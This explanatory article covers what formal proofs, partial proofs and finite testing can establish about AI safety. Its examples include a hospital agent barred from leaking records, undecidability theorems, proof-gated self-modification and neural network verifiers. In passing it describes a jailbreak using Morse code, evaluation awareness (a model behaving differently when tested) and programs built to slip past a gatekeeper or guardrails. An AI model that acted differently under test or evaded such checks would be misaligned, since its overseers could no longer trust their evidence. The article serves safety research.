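# What formal verification, partial verification and finite testing can show about AI safety

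## What do verification and testing each claim?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a computer system, as modelled, meets a written requirement in every case the model covers. Finite testing means running the system on a limited number of cases and drawing conclusions from the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that tests can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that it has none.

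The argument matters for artificial intelligence because a modern AI model gets its behaviour from training. With ordinary software, somebody wrote down what the program does, and a proof can follow the text line by line. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of an international conference on AI safety, defines an AI model as a program "often automatically created by learning from data". Engineers can read every number inside such a model, but nobody wrote those numbers as rules. A developer can add a rule in plain English to the model's instructions, yet whether the model obeys it still depends on what the model learned.

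The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of an expert assessment, describes several companies that released new models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, the report says that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models behave in certain ways. Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after the system's release. As of 2025, they did not think that formal verification could give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable systems either.

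### A proof about a program of a few lines

A proof about a system requires a specification and a system model. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. The system model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and the proof applies to this description. A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and reports whether the system meets the specification.

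Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in, and its introductory guide uses a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number. Put into plain words, the program reads:

```
input: a whole number x
promise: the result is at least 0
when x is negative, give back −x
in all other cases, give back x
```

The line that starts with "promise" is the specification. It requires the result to be zero or more for any whole number x. The proof has two cases. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is above zero. Otherwise it returns x, which is already zero or more. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so this proves the specification for all of them without running the program. A test that inputs −3 and gets back 3 shows that the program works for −3. Most readers will feel sure that it also works for −4, but their confidence comes from reading the code,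 which gives them most of what they need for the proof.

The proof is valid, but a program can meet a specification without doing what the programmer wanted. For example, a program that ignores its input and always returns 0 also meets this one. To exclude that program, the programmer has to add a requirement, such as that the result equal either x or −x. A proof settles only verification, which Song and colleagues put as "did I build the system right?" Engineers treat validation, "did I build the right system?", as a separate question.

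The system model can also fail to match the real system. The proof above uses whole numbers with no upper or lower limit, but the standard integer type in the Java language runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, so Java's own absolute-value function returns it unchanged, as a negative number. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, the change request that gave Java a safer version of the function, describes this as "surprising, but true". The entry *MathAbsoluteNegative* in Error Prone, a tool that checks Java code for likely mistakes, warns programmers about the same case. Ten thousand tests on random inputs would have about one chance in 430,000 of hitting it. A verifier that modelled Java's arithmetic accurately would not approve the function.

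Dijkstra addressed the objection that real machines lack perfect arithmetic. He replied that a programmer who assumes an ideal machine should not be surprised when the program fails on an imperfect one, and should state at the outset which properties of the machine the proof relies on. Every guarantee from formal verification is likewise complete, but only under its stated assumptions.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's verdict on testing also has an exception. If a program has finitely many possible inputs, testers can try them all, and the result is a proof. Java's absolute-value function has about 4.3 billion inputs, which an ordinary computer can run through in seconds or minutes. But trying every input quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers.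 It had 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at the speed of his university's machine would have taken more than 10,000 years. A computer that did a billion multiplications a second would still need about seven months, and for two 64-bit numbers it would need far longer than the age of the universe. A program that reads email has even more possible inputs.

### Sound and complete verifiers

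A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets the specification. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer notes in *Soundness and Completeness* that either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Verifiers in practical use mostly keep soundness and give up some completeness. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, model a verifier as a procedure that answers either "true" or "don't know". An answer of "don't know" does not show that the program is wrong. When Dafny rejects a program, for example, the code may be wrong, or it may be right but Dafny could not find the proof. According to Dafny's guide, these cases can be hard to tell apart.

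By contrast, a set of tests that checks for the right thing is complete but not sound. A company that approves any program that passes all the tests will never reject one that meets the specification, but it may approve one that fails on an input nobody tried. Meyer considers missed errors more damaging than false alarms, but warns that programmers soon abandon a tool that gives too many false alarms. They would also abandon a sound verifier that returned "don't know" for every AI model anyone cared about.

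### Four claims about a hospital agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that consists of a language model and software that lets the model read patient records and send email. The hospital's one firm rule is that the agent must never send a patient record outside the hospital.

That rule is clear enough for a member of staff, but it is not yet a specification. Somebody has to decide whether a diagnosis without a name counts as a record, and whether a patient's family doctor in the next town counts as outside. Suppose the hospital has settled such points. People who vouch for the agent could then be making any of these claims:

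1. Testers saw no leak in 10,000 tests.
2. The agent leaks a record in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks.
3. The mail gateway blocks every outgoing message that carries a record number.
4. The agent can never leak a record.

The claim about 10,000 tests covers only what happened in those tests. Supporting it requires a log of the tests and a reliable way to check for leaks. This check is easy to get wrong. For example, a script that searches the agent's messages for record numbers will miss an email that describes a patient's illness in ordinary prose. If the log and the check are good, the claim is true, and it stays true even if the agent later leaks a record.

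"Fewer than one in 1,000 tasks" is a claim about the agent's failure rate, the probability that it violates its specification on one case from actual use. Supporting this claim takes more than the test log. The testers must have drawn their cases at random from the kind of work the agent will do, since 10,000 appointment reminders give the hospital little evidence about discharge letters. They need a statistical calculation that turns the number of clean tests into a bound with a stated level of confidence. The agent must also behave in use as it did under test. This condition fails if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. An agent can satisfy the claim and still leak records. If it handled 2,000 tasks a day and leaked in one of every 10,000, it would send out a record about every five days.

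The hospital's outgoing email passes through the mail gateway, which is an ordinary program, and a proof can support a claim about every message. The specification might be that the gateway never forwards a message to an outside address if the text contains a record number in the hospital's format. The system model covers the gateway's code and the machine that runs it, but not the language model, so the proof holds whatever the agent writes. The hospital also needs evidence that the installed gateway is the one in the proof and that no mail bypasses it. An email that gives a patient's name and diagnosis but no record number satisfies the specification but breaks the hospital's rule, much as the program that always returns 0 satisfies "zero or more".

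To prove that the agent can never leak a record, someone would need a specification of "leak" that covers every form a record can take and every route out of the building. The system model would have to describe the language model, the software around it and anything in the hospital that could affect either, and the proof would have to cover every input and every sequence of actions. Some researchers aim for guarantees of roughly this strength under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Testing can refute the claim by finding a single leak, but no number of clean tests can confirm it.

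If the agent can never leak, its failure rate is zero and a fair test will find no leaks. The weaker claims, even several of them together, don't prove that the agent can never leak. For example, an email with a name and a diagnosis can pass through a perfect gateway and be too rare to appear in 10,000 tests. The hospital may decide to accept that risk. Such a decision usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include both proofs and test results.

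### What a partial proof leaves out

The gateway proof is an example of partial verification, a deliberately limited proof. A proof can be limited in several ways, and each leaves something different unproved.

A proof may cover only one property. In addition to whatever the programmer specifies, Dafny proves that a program is free of certain run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. If the hospital had a proof that all the software around its agent was free of these errors, it still would not know where the records go.

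A proof may concern one component, such as the gateway. Song and colleagues note that guarantees can be given for some modules of an AI system and not others, which leaves less to control by other means. How much this helps depends on the remaining parts. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p<sup>N</sup>. For 1,000 components at 99.9 per cent each, that is about 37 per cent. Proving one component correct barely raises this figure, but the proof is more useful for safety if that component stands between the others and the harm, as the gateway is meant to do.

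A proof can also cover a single action. For example, before an agent sends an email, a checker could require a proof that sending this message to this address meets the specification, and block the email if there isn't one. Nobody has to predict what the agent will write later. But the guarantee covers only actions that pass through the checker, and only the properties in its specification.

Finally, a proof may cover a bounded set of inputs. Cousot and colleagues give the example of programs that finish running on every input up to some number n. A technique called bounded model checking handles properties of this kind. The hospital's engineers might prove the gateway correct for all messages of up to 500 characters. This proof would cover far more messages than anyone could test one at a time, but it would not cover longer ones.

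A claim can have more than one of these limits. The gateway claim concerns only one property of one component, but it covers all messages. Cost is the main reason to accept such limits. In *Lightweight formal methods* (1996), Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing estimated that a proof usually costs about ten times as much as writing the specification, and many projects cannot afford even the specification. They urged engineers to formalise only the parts of a system where the risk justifies it. They also recommended analysis that gives up on proofs in order to find errors more reliably. They thought the main problem with conventional testing was that it misses so many bugs, because it samples such a small share of the cases.

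### What "general-purpose" would add

General-purpose verification would remove these limits, but the term can mean two things. One is a proof that covers everything a single AI system might do, for any user and in any setting. For the hospital, that would mean proving that the agent can never leak and that it meets all the hospital's other requirements.

A more ambitious goal is a universal verifier, which would be sound and complete, giving the right answer for every possible program. A laboratory could submit any new model with any specification and always receive a yes or a no, even if nobody had designed the model with proof in mind. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Meyer cautions that such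 results rule out an analyser that is right about all programs, but leave open whether one can be right about the particular program being checked.

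## Do undecidability theorems rule out proofs of AI safety?

Rice's theorem rules out a universal verifier, which could decide whether any given program is safe, but a hospital needs only a proof about one agent. So it does not follow from this theorem or related ones that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe, as some recent papers conclude. The proofs of these theorems are short, and they show fairly exactly what is impossible.

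### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Suppose an algorithm D could. A programmer could then use D to write a program G that takes the code of any program as its input. G uses D to check whether that program would stop if given its own code, and then does the opposite. It runs forever if D answers "stops" and stops if D answers "runs forever". When G is given its own code, either answer from D is wrong, so D cannot exist.

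If a program stops, running it for long enough will show that it does. But a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow, so waiting can't confirm that it never will.

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to every property that depends only on what a program does, provided some programs have it and others don't. It does not apply to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to check. Whether a program ever leaks a patient record depends on what it does, so the theorem applies.

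The proof shows that if a verifier could correctly determine, for any program, whether that program ever emails a record outside the hospital, the verifier could also be used to solve the halting problem.

1. Take any program M and any input w, where the question is whether M stops on w.
2. Write a new program P that first runs M on w, with M's own access to email switched off. If M stops, P then emails a patient record to an outside address.
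3. P leaks a record if M stops, and never leaks one if M runs forever.
4. Give P to V. If V's answer is that P leaks, then M stops on w. If V's answer is that P never leaks, then M runs forever.

P is easy to write even when nobody knows whether M stops. V would therefore solve the halting problem for every M and w. That is impossible, so V cannot exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same construction, with a program that performs a forbidden action only if another program halts.

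The argument works for other properties with a small change. We choose a program Q so that exactly one of Q and an idle program, which runs forever and does nothing, has the property. We then make P behave like Q once M has stopped. If M never stops, P behaves like the idle program. A universal verifier for the property could therefore tell from P whether M stops, which would again solve the halting problem.

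### What Gödel's theorem adds

Rice's theorem limits algorithms that must handle every program. Engineers working on one program can look for a proof by any method, but Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem limits what they can find. It applies to any consistent system of axioms and rules that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Every such system leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof.

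Some of these statements are about safe programs. Suppose a proof system proves only true statements. If it could prove the safety of every safe program, a computer could run any program to see whether it leaks while searching all possible proofs in order of length. It would eventually find either a leak or a proof of safety, making it a universal verifier, which is impossible. So some safe programs have no proof of safety in the system.

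Pérez-Acle describes a safe program that a sound verifier cannot prove safe. The program searches for a proof that it is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the proof system is sound, there is no such proof, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is not much longer than the verifier. For four simple sound verifiers, with 64 to 409 characters of code, Pérez-Acle built such programs by adding fewer than 950 characters to each.

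Anyone who trusts the proof system can see, from outside it, that this program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply this observation to AI. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim (it may abstain), and trusted if people assume that it is safe. For any such system, they construct a program that will stop. People can easily prove this, but the system can never conclude it. They infer that a safe and trusted system cannot match people on every task. The result holds for their definitions, but the people's proof assumes that the system is safe, and the program is constructed specifically to defeat one verifier, so a hospital, for example, would have no reason to install it.

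Ordinary-looking programs can also be hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle's example checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, so nobody could then prove the program safe. A proof of the conjecture would show that it is.

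### From every program to one program

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour, and that powerful models will therefore be unpredictable. This confuses a system's expressive power with the behaviour of each program it can run. The absolute-value program can be written in a language that can express every computation, and the proof about it is just as strong there. Strictly speaking, the safety of one fixed program is always decidable, because the question has a single answer and an algorithm that just prints that answer is correct, but it is hard to find out which answer that is.

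The theorems also allow a sound verifier that rejects some safe programs. The type checkers built into many programming languages work this way. A typical type checker rejects a program that tries to multiply a name by a number, even if the faulty line would never run. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the line. Pérez-Acle's more safety-critical example is the verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel. The verifier admits only extensions it can prove safe.

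No verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. For some properties, a verifier can be sound and complete if it doesn't always have to finish. To verify that programs stop, for example, one can run each program and approve it when it stops, though this runs forever on programs that don't. Pérez-Acle proves that this is impossible for a rule of the form "never leak a record": no procedure approves all the safe programs and only those, even if it may run forever on unsafe ones. A sound verifier for such a rule must therefore be incomplete.

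How much this matters depends on which programs people need. A gatekeeper can work from any checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every program it must refuse. Pérez-Acle also went through all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a very small language. Checking methods that are never wrong certified 98.2 per cent of them for safety. These are toy programs, and the figure is little evidence about AI agents, but it shows that incomplete methods can still reach a verdict in nearly every case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can verify alignment in general, but grants that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

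Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has argued alongside the physicist Max Tegmark for provably safe AI, replies to the halting problem that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design their systems so that a proof of safety is possible. Programmers who use Dafny already do this when they write code and its specification together and revise both until the verifier accepts them. The reply seems to answer the undecidability argument. But it depends on whether systems built this way can do the work that people want from AI, which the theorems cannot settle, and today's language models were not trained to make such proofs possible.

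### Does it help that real computers are finite?

The theorems assume programs with unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This yields an unlimited number of systems, each proved to have that property. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt.

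An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2<sup>L</sup> of them, and a verifier could in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues call this problem decidable but intractable. A 500-character message at eight bits per character is 4,000 bits long, so the number of possible messages has 1,205 digits.

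They therefore suggest a filter instead. A "judge" function checks each output before release and replaces it with a harmless default if it violates the specification. The combined system then meets the specification whatever the network does. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. The hospital's mail gateway is such a filter, and its judge looks only for record numbers.

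An agent calls its model repeatedly, so it may run forever even if every call halts. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine each one. They state that halting allows an algorithm to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make the system aligned.

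Even that requires a limit on input size as well as running time. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and leaks a record if M has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever leaks means deciding whether M halts, which is the halting problem. The networks that Melo and colleagues discuss avoid this problem because their inputs have a fixed length.

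Gumbau Mezquita answers them with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns statements of first-order logic, which describe objects and the relations between them using "for all" and "there exists". Some of these statements are true in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list all of those statements and no others, let alone decide whether a given statement is one of them. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a statement that describes a run of M from start to stop. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if M stops. The negation of the statement is then true in every finite structure if and only if M never stops, so an algorithm that listed all such truths could confirm every case of non-halting, which no algorithm can do.

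Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible configuration of hardware and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He grants that an exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite system is safe, though in the worst case it would require an impractical amount of computation.

This does not refute Melo and colleagues, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when the size of the structures has no limit. Their proposal sets a limit, which leaves finitely many cases. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system might turn itself into any finite configuration, but a system confined to one computer cannot outgrow that computer's memory. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, also leaves individual cases open. It rules out an algorithm that decides every statement, but a particular statement may still have a proof that covers structures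 of every size.

A theorem of Pérez-Acle's is a more serious obstacle to using finiteness. Suppose the question is whether a program performs a forbidden action within its first T steps. Running the program for T steps gives the answer, and any verifier that is always right must take roughly that many steps on some programs, even if it can read their code. This is because a programmer can write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the verdict arrives well before step T, it is wrong.

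Pérez-Acle tried this on eight verifiers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. At every limit, the verifier that ran each program for the full period was always right, and each of the others was wrong about the program written against it. A computer with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, so verifying such a program can take on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps. Again, the result does not apply to a verifier that may answer "don't know". It also does not establish how much computation is needed to verify actual neural networks.

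### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about today's agent may not apply to the version that replaces it. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an update rule, which takes a program's code and returns the code of its successor. He shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine whether an update preserves a program's status, meaning that the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. One condition is that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety.

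From this he concludes that no algorithm, given a program already known to be safe, can determine whether its next version will be safe. If so, only a system whose behavior has stopped changing could have a lasting safety certificate. The conclusion goes beyond the theorem, whose proof relies on programs whose safety is unknown. It does not hold in his own example, where "safe" means giving an answer on every input and the update rule always produces a program that answers on at most one input. The next version of a safe program is then never safe, so an algorithm can correctly answer "no" every time.

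A weaker version of the conclusion is true: for some update rules, no algorithm can always tell whether a safe program's successor will also be safe. Suppose the current program only stores another program M and an input w, and its successor is the program P from the proof of Rice's theorem, which leaks a record if M stops on w. The current program is safe, but an algorithm that could always tell whether the successor is safe would solve the halting problem. People who let a system rewrite itself without restriction therefore cannot count on a general way to predict whether its successors will be safe.

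The hospital can prevent this by having a separate checker install a new version of the agent only if it comes with a proof that this version never leaks a record and never bypasses the checker. If the first version also has such a proof, no version ever leaks a record, however many updates there are. Under this rule no safe program has an unsafe successor, so Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not apply.

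He accepts that a small fixed set of permitted changes would put a system outside his theorem. He is more sceptical about requiring a proof at each step, which in his view only prevents a new version from acting before its check is finished. But the agent in this example can keep changing what it does and still have a guarantee at every stage, which he concludes is impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a verifier weaker than the system it supervises will have blind spots, because it can inspect only a finite part of the system's behaviour. This is true of testing, but a proof works from the code, so a short proof can cover every whole number in the absolute-value program. The verifier also doesn't need to be as capable as the system, because the system can do the harder task of finding the proof and the verifier only has to confirm that each step follows.

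The main drawback of requiring proofs is that the checker rejects some good updates. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates that accept or reject proposed updates to an AI system. They prove, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, that no gate that always finishes can accept exactly the real improvements. For any such gate, there is an update that is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. A gate that requires proofs always finishes and accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. A computer could list every update such a gate could accept by going through all possible proofs. Moser and colleagues show that no computer could list all the real improvements, so the gate must miss some. It must miss infinitely many, because a finite number could be added to the list by hand to complete it.

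Another difficulty arises when an agent has to approve its own successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, is a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. According to *Goedel Machines*, it could even replace its axioms and goals if the new ones were provably better by the standards of the old. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a related chain of agents, each of which proves that creating the next one will achieve a fixed goal.

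If the successor will also act on proofs, the first agent has to know that whatever the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything provable in it is true. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent cannot even affirm that its own reasoning is sound before the change, and mentions limiting which parts of its code the agent may rewrite.

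The hospital's separate checker avoids the obstacle in roughly that way. Each proof covers only what one version does until the next replaces it, and people vouch for the proof system from outside. The drawback is that the agent cannot upgrade the checker or its axioms, so people have to decide when to do that. Agents that weigh probabilities instead of demanding proof may also avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results for such agents.

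Proofs may be too hard to get for a system that learns. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof for each update with statistical evidence of improvement, which gives a weaker guarantee. A gate that relies on a limited measurement can also approve a series of updates that gradually make an agent less capable. In an example based on a proof by Moser and colleagues, an agent can solve all of ten tasks, but too slowly for the gate's time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to do another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

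### Two impossibility results about rules for AI

Pérez-Acle's main theorem is about an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. The theorem assumes that the programming language can express any computation, that nothing limits how long a program may run, and that the rules judge only visible behaviour. For the three kinds of rule that Pérez-Acle considers, no pair of rulebooks can sort all programs correctly:

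| Kind of rule | A hospital version | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Never email a record number to an outside address | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | Send the same emails whichever of two diagnoses is in the file | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | Reply to every request | No | No |

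A leak of the second kind is hard to confirm because the gatekeeper has to compare two runs. If only one run has sent an email, the other may be slower and may still send it. This version of the rule is closer to what the hospital wants than a ban on record numbers, because it also covers a diagnosis written in ordinary prose.

The theorem is about the worst case. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent broke the safety rule. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs rarely delay a violation for long, but someone who knows the length of the test can easily write a program that breaks the rule only after the test ends. The danger from an AI agent therefore depends a good deal on whether it writes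 programs to get past the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle does not claim that the random programs resemble what deployed agents write.

He recommends that people who want checkable rules require, where possible, something a program visibly does, such as asking for approval before it first writes any data. Otherwise, they can accept a conservative list that excludes some compliant programs, or enforce the rule while the program runs. Requiring a visible action may change what the rule achieves. If the hospital required the agent to get a sign-off before its first email, evidence could confirm that it got the sign-off, but not that the emails contained no records.

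In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails, meaning the rules and filters around an AI system, is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), assumes a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that confirms only statements with valid proofs. One version allows prompts of unlimited length, and another covers the finite lengths that real systems accept. Vassilev concludes that every policy has some prompts that will evade it, though the proof gives no method for finding them.

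The argument does not establish this. Vassilev adapts a proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and the statement that the checker cannot confirm has the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". That statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether the policy forbids it or whether a filter would stop it. The theorem applies even to a filter that refuses every prompt and so lets nothing through. A claim in the spirit of Rice's theorem would be easier to defend: if an AI system can run any computation, no filter can block every request that leads to a forbidden output and allow all the others. Developers could still block all the forbidden outputs if they were willing to refuse many harmless requests.

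NIST advises organisations to keep searching for prompts that defeat their safeguards, update the safeguards as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice is reasonable, and the large and growing body of known attacks that Vassilev also cites supports it better than the theorem does.

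## What can be proved about a neural network itself?

The undecidability theorems do not apply to a trained neural network with fixed weights and inputs of limited length, so the limit on proofs is the amount of computation they need. Verifiers can now settle precise questions about image classifiers and small controllers in seconds or minutes. They do not yet scale to a whole language model, and the properties they prove are much narrower than safety.

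A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In many networks this function is the ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Training sets the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters.

A specification for a network consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. Researchers have mostly studied local robustness. A network is locally robust around a photo it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the photo's by at most a small amount.

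### How hard the problem is in general

Verifying a neural network means determining whether any allowed input violates the specification. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, in the paper that introduced their verifier Reluplex. Running the network once is enough to confirm that a given input violates the specification, but finding such an input, or establishing that none exists, can be as hard as the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for all such puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount the result in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* and note that complete verifiers therefore rely on a search that can take exponential time.

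The proof works by writing a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and a solution sets each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause "a or b or c", it computes 1 − relu(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. For "not c", it uses 1 − c in place of c. A second output rules out values such as 0.5 by adding up a − relu(2a − 1) over all the variables, which gives 0 only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution if and only if some input makes every clause 1 and the second output 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would solve every such puzzle quickly.

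Language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text draw on other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer whose attention always picks out a single position. The paper considers the problem of deciding whether any text, of any length, makes the transformer answer yes. If "yes" meant "email the record", the hospital would be asking whether any text could trigger a leak. The paper proves that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case solving it takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

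The problem is this hard because a small transformer can answer yes only to enormously long texts. In one of their examples, the text must count in binary from 0000 to 1111, which the transformer can check just by comparing each number with the one before it. By arranging such counts in rows, they construct transformers that answer yes only to texts of at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> symbols, although the transformers' size grows only polynomially in n. For n = 10, that is more than 10<sup>308</sup> symbols.

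No deployed model reads texts of that length. With a realistic length limit, anyone can again check a violation by running the model once, so the problem is no harder than an NP-complete one. Real models also spread their attention over several positions, though *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) points out that they often concentrate it on very few. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters, since these may be easier to verify.

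If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, every verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish will be slow on some networks. The theorems do not imply that any particular network is one of them. For example, a network whose last layer multiplies everything by zero is trivial to verify, however large it is.

The difficulty of verification also depends on how the network is written. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. The competition also included 100 networks that encode random logic puzzles of the kind used in the NP-completeness proof. These puzzles had up to 100 variables, and so up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of true and false, but four verifiers solved them all.

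### Bounds and case splits

A very small network shows how these verifiers work. It has one input x between −1 and 1. Its output, y = relu(x) + relu(−x), is the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. The specification to verify is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval bound propagation, the cheapest method, works out a range for each unit in turn:

1. Since x lies in [−1, 1], relu(x) lies in [0, 1].
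2. Since −x also lies in [−1, 1], relu(−x) lies in [0, 1].
3. The sum y therefore lies in [0, 2].

The range [0, 2] contains the true range, so the method is sound. But the range also contains values above 1.5, so the verifier returns "don't know". The method ignores that both units depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

Branch-and-bound avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, relu(−x) is 0 and relu(x) is x, so y lies in [0, 1]. If x is negative, relu(x) is 0 and relu(−x) is −x, so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the specification.

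A unit is undecided if its input could be positive or negative. With k undecided units, there can be up to 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of signs to examine. The networks in one well-known test set, which give pilots advice on avoiding collisions, have only 300 units each, but that allows up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, which is more than 10<sup>90</sup>. Verifiers avoid examining most of these combinations by computing new bounds after each split and dropping any branch that already meets the specification.

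Better bounds also reduce the need to split. A family of methods called CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines and tracks how the lines depend on the original input. In the example, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x's cancel in the sum, which gives y ≤ 1 without a split. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, but interval bounds are usually much looser. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin substituted intervals for part of the CROWN calculation, the bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units and by up to 792 in one with six.

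### What verifiers could do in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Thirteen verifiers took part in July 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams for the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved that the network met the specification in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

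Five of the sets of problems give an idea of the range:

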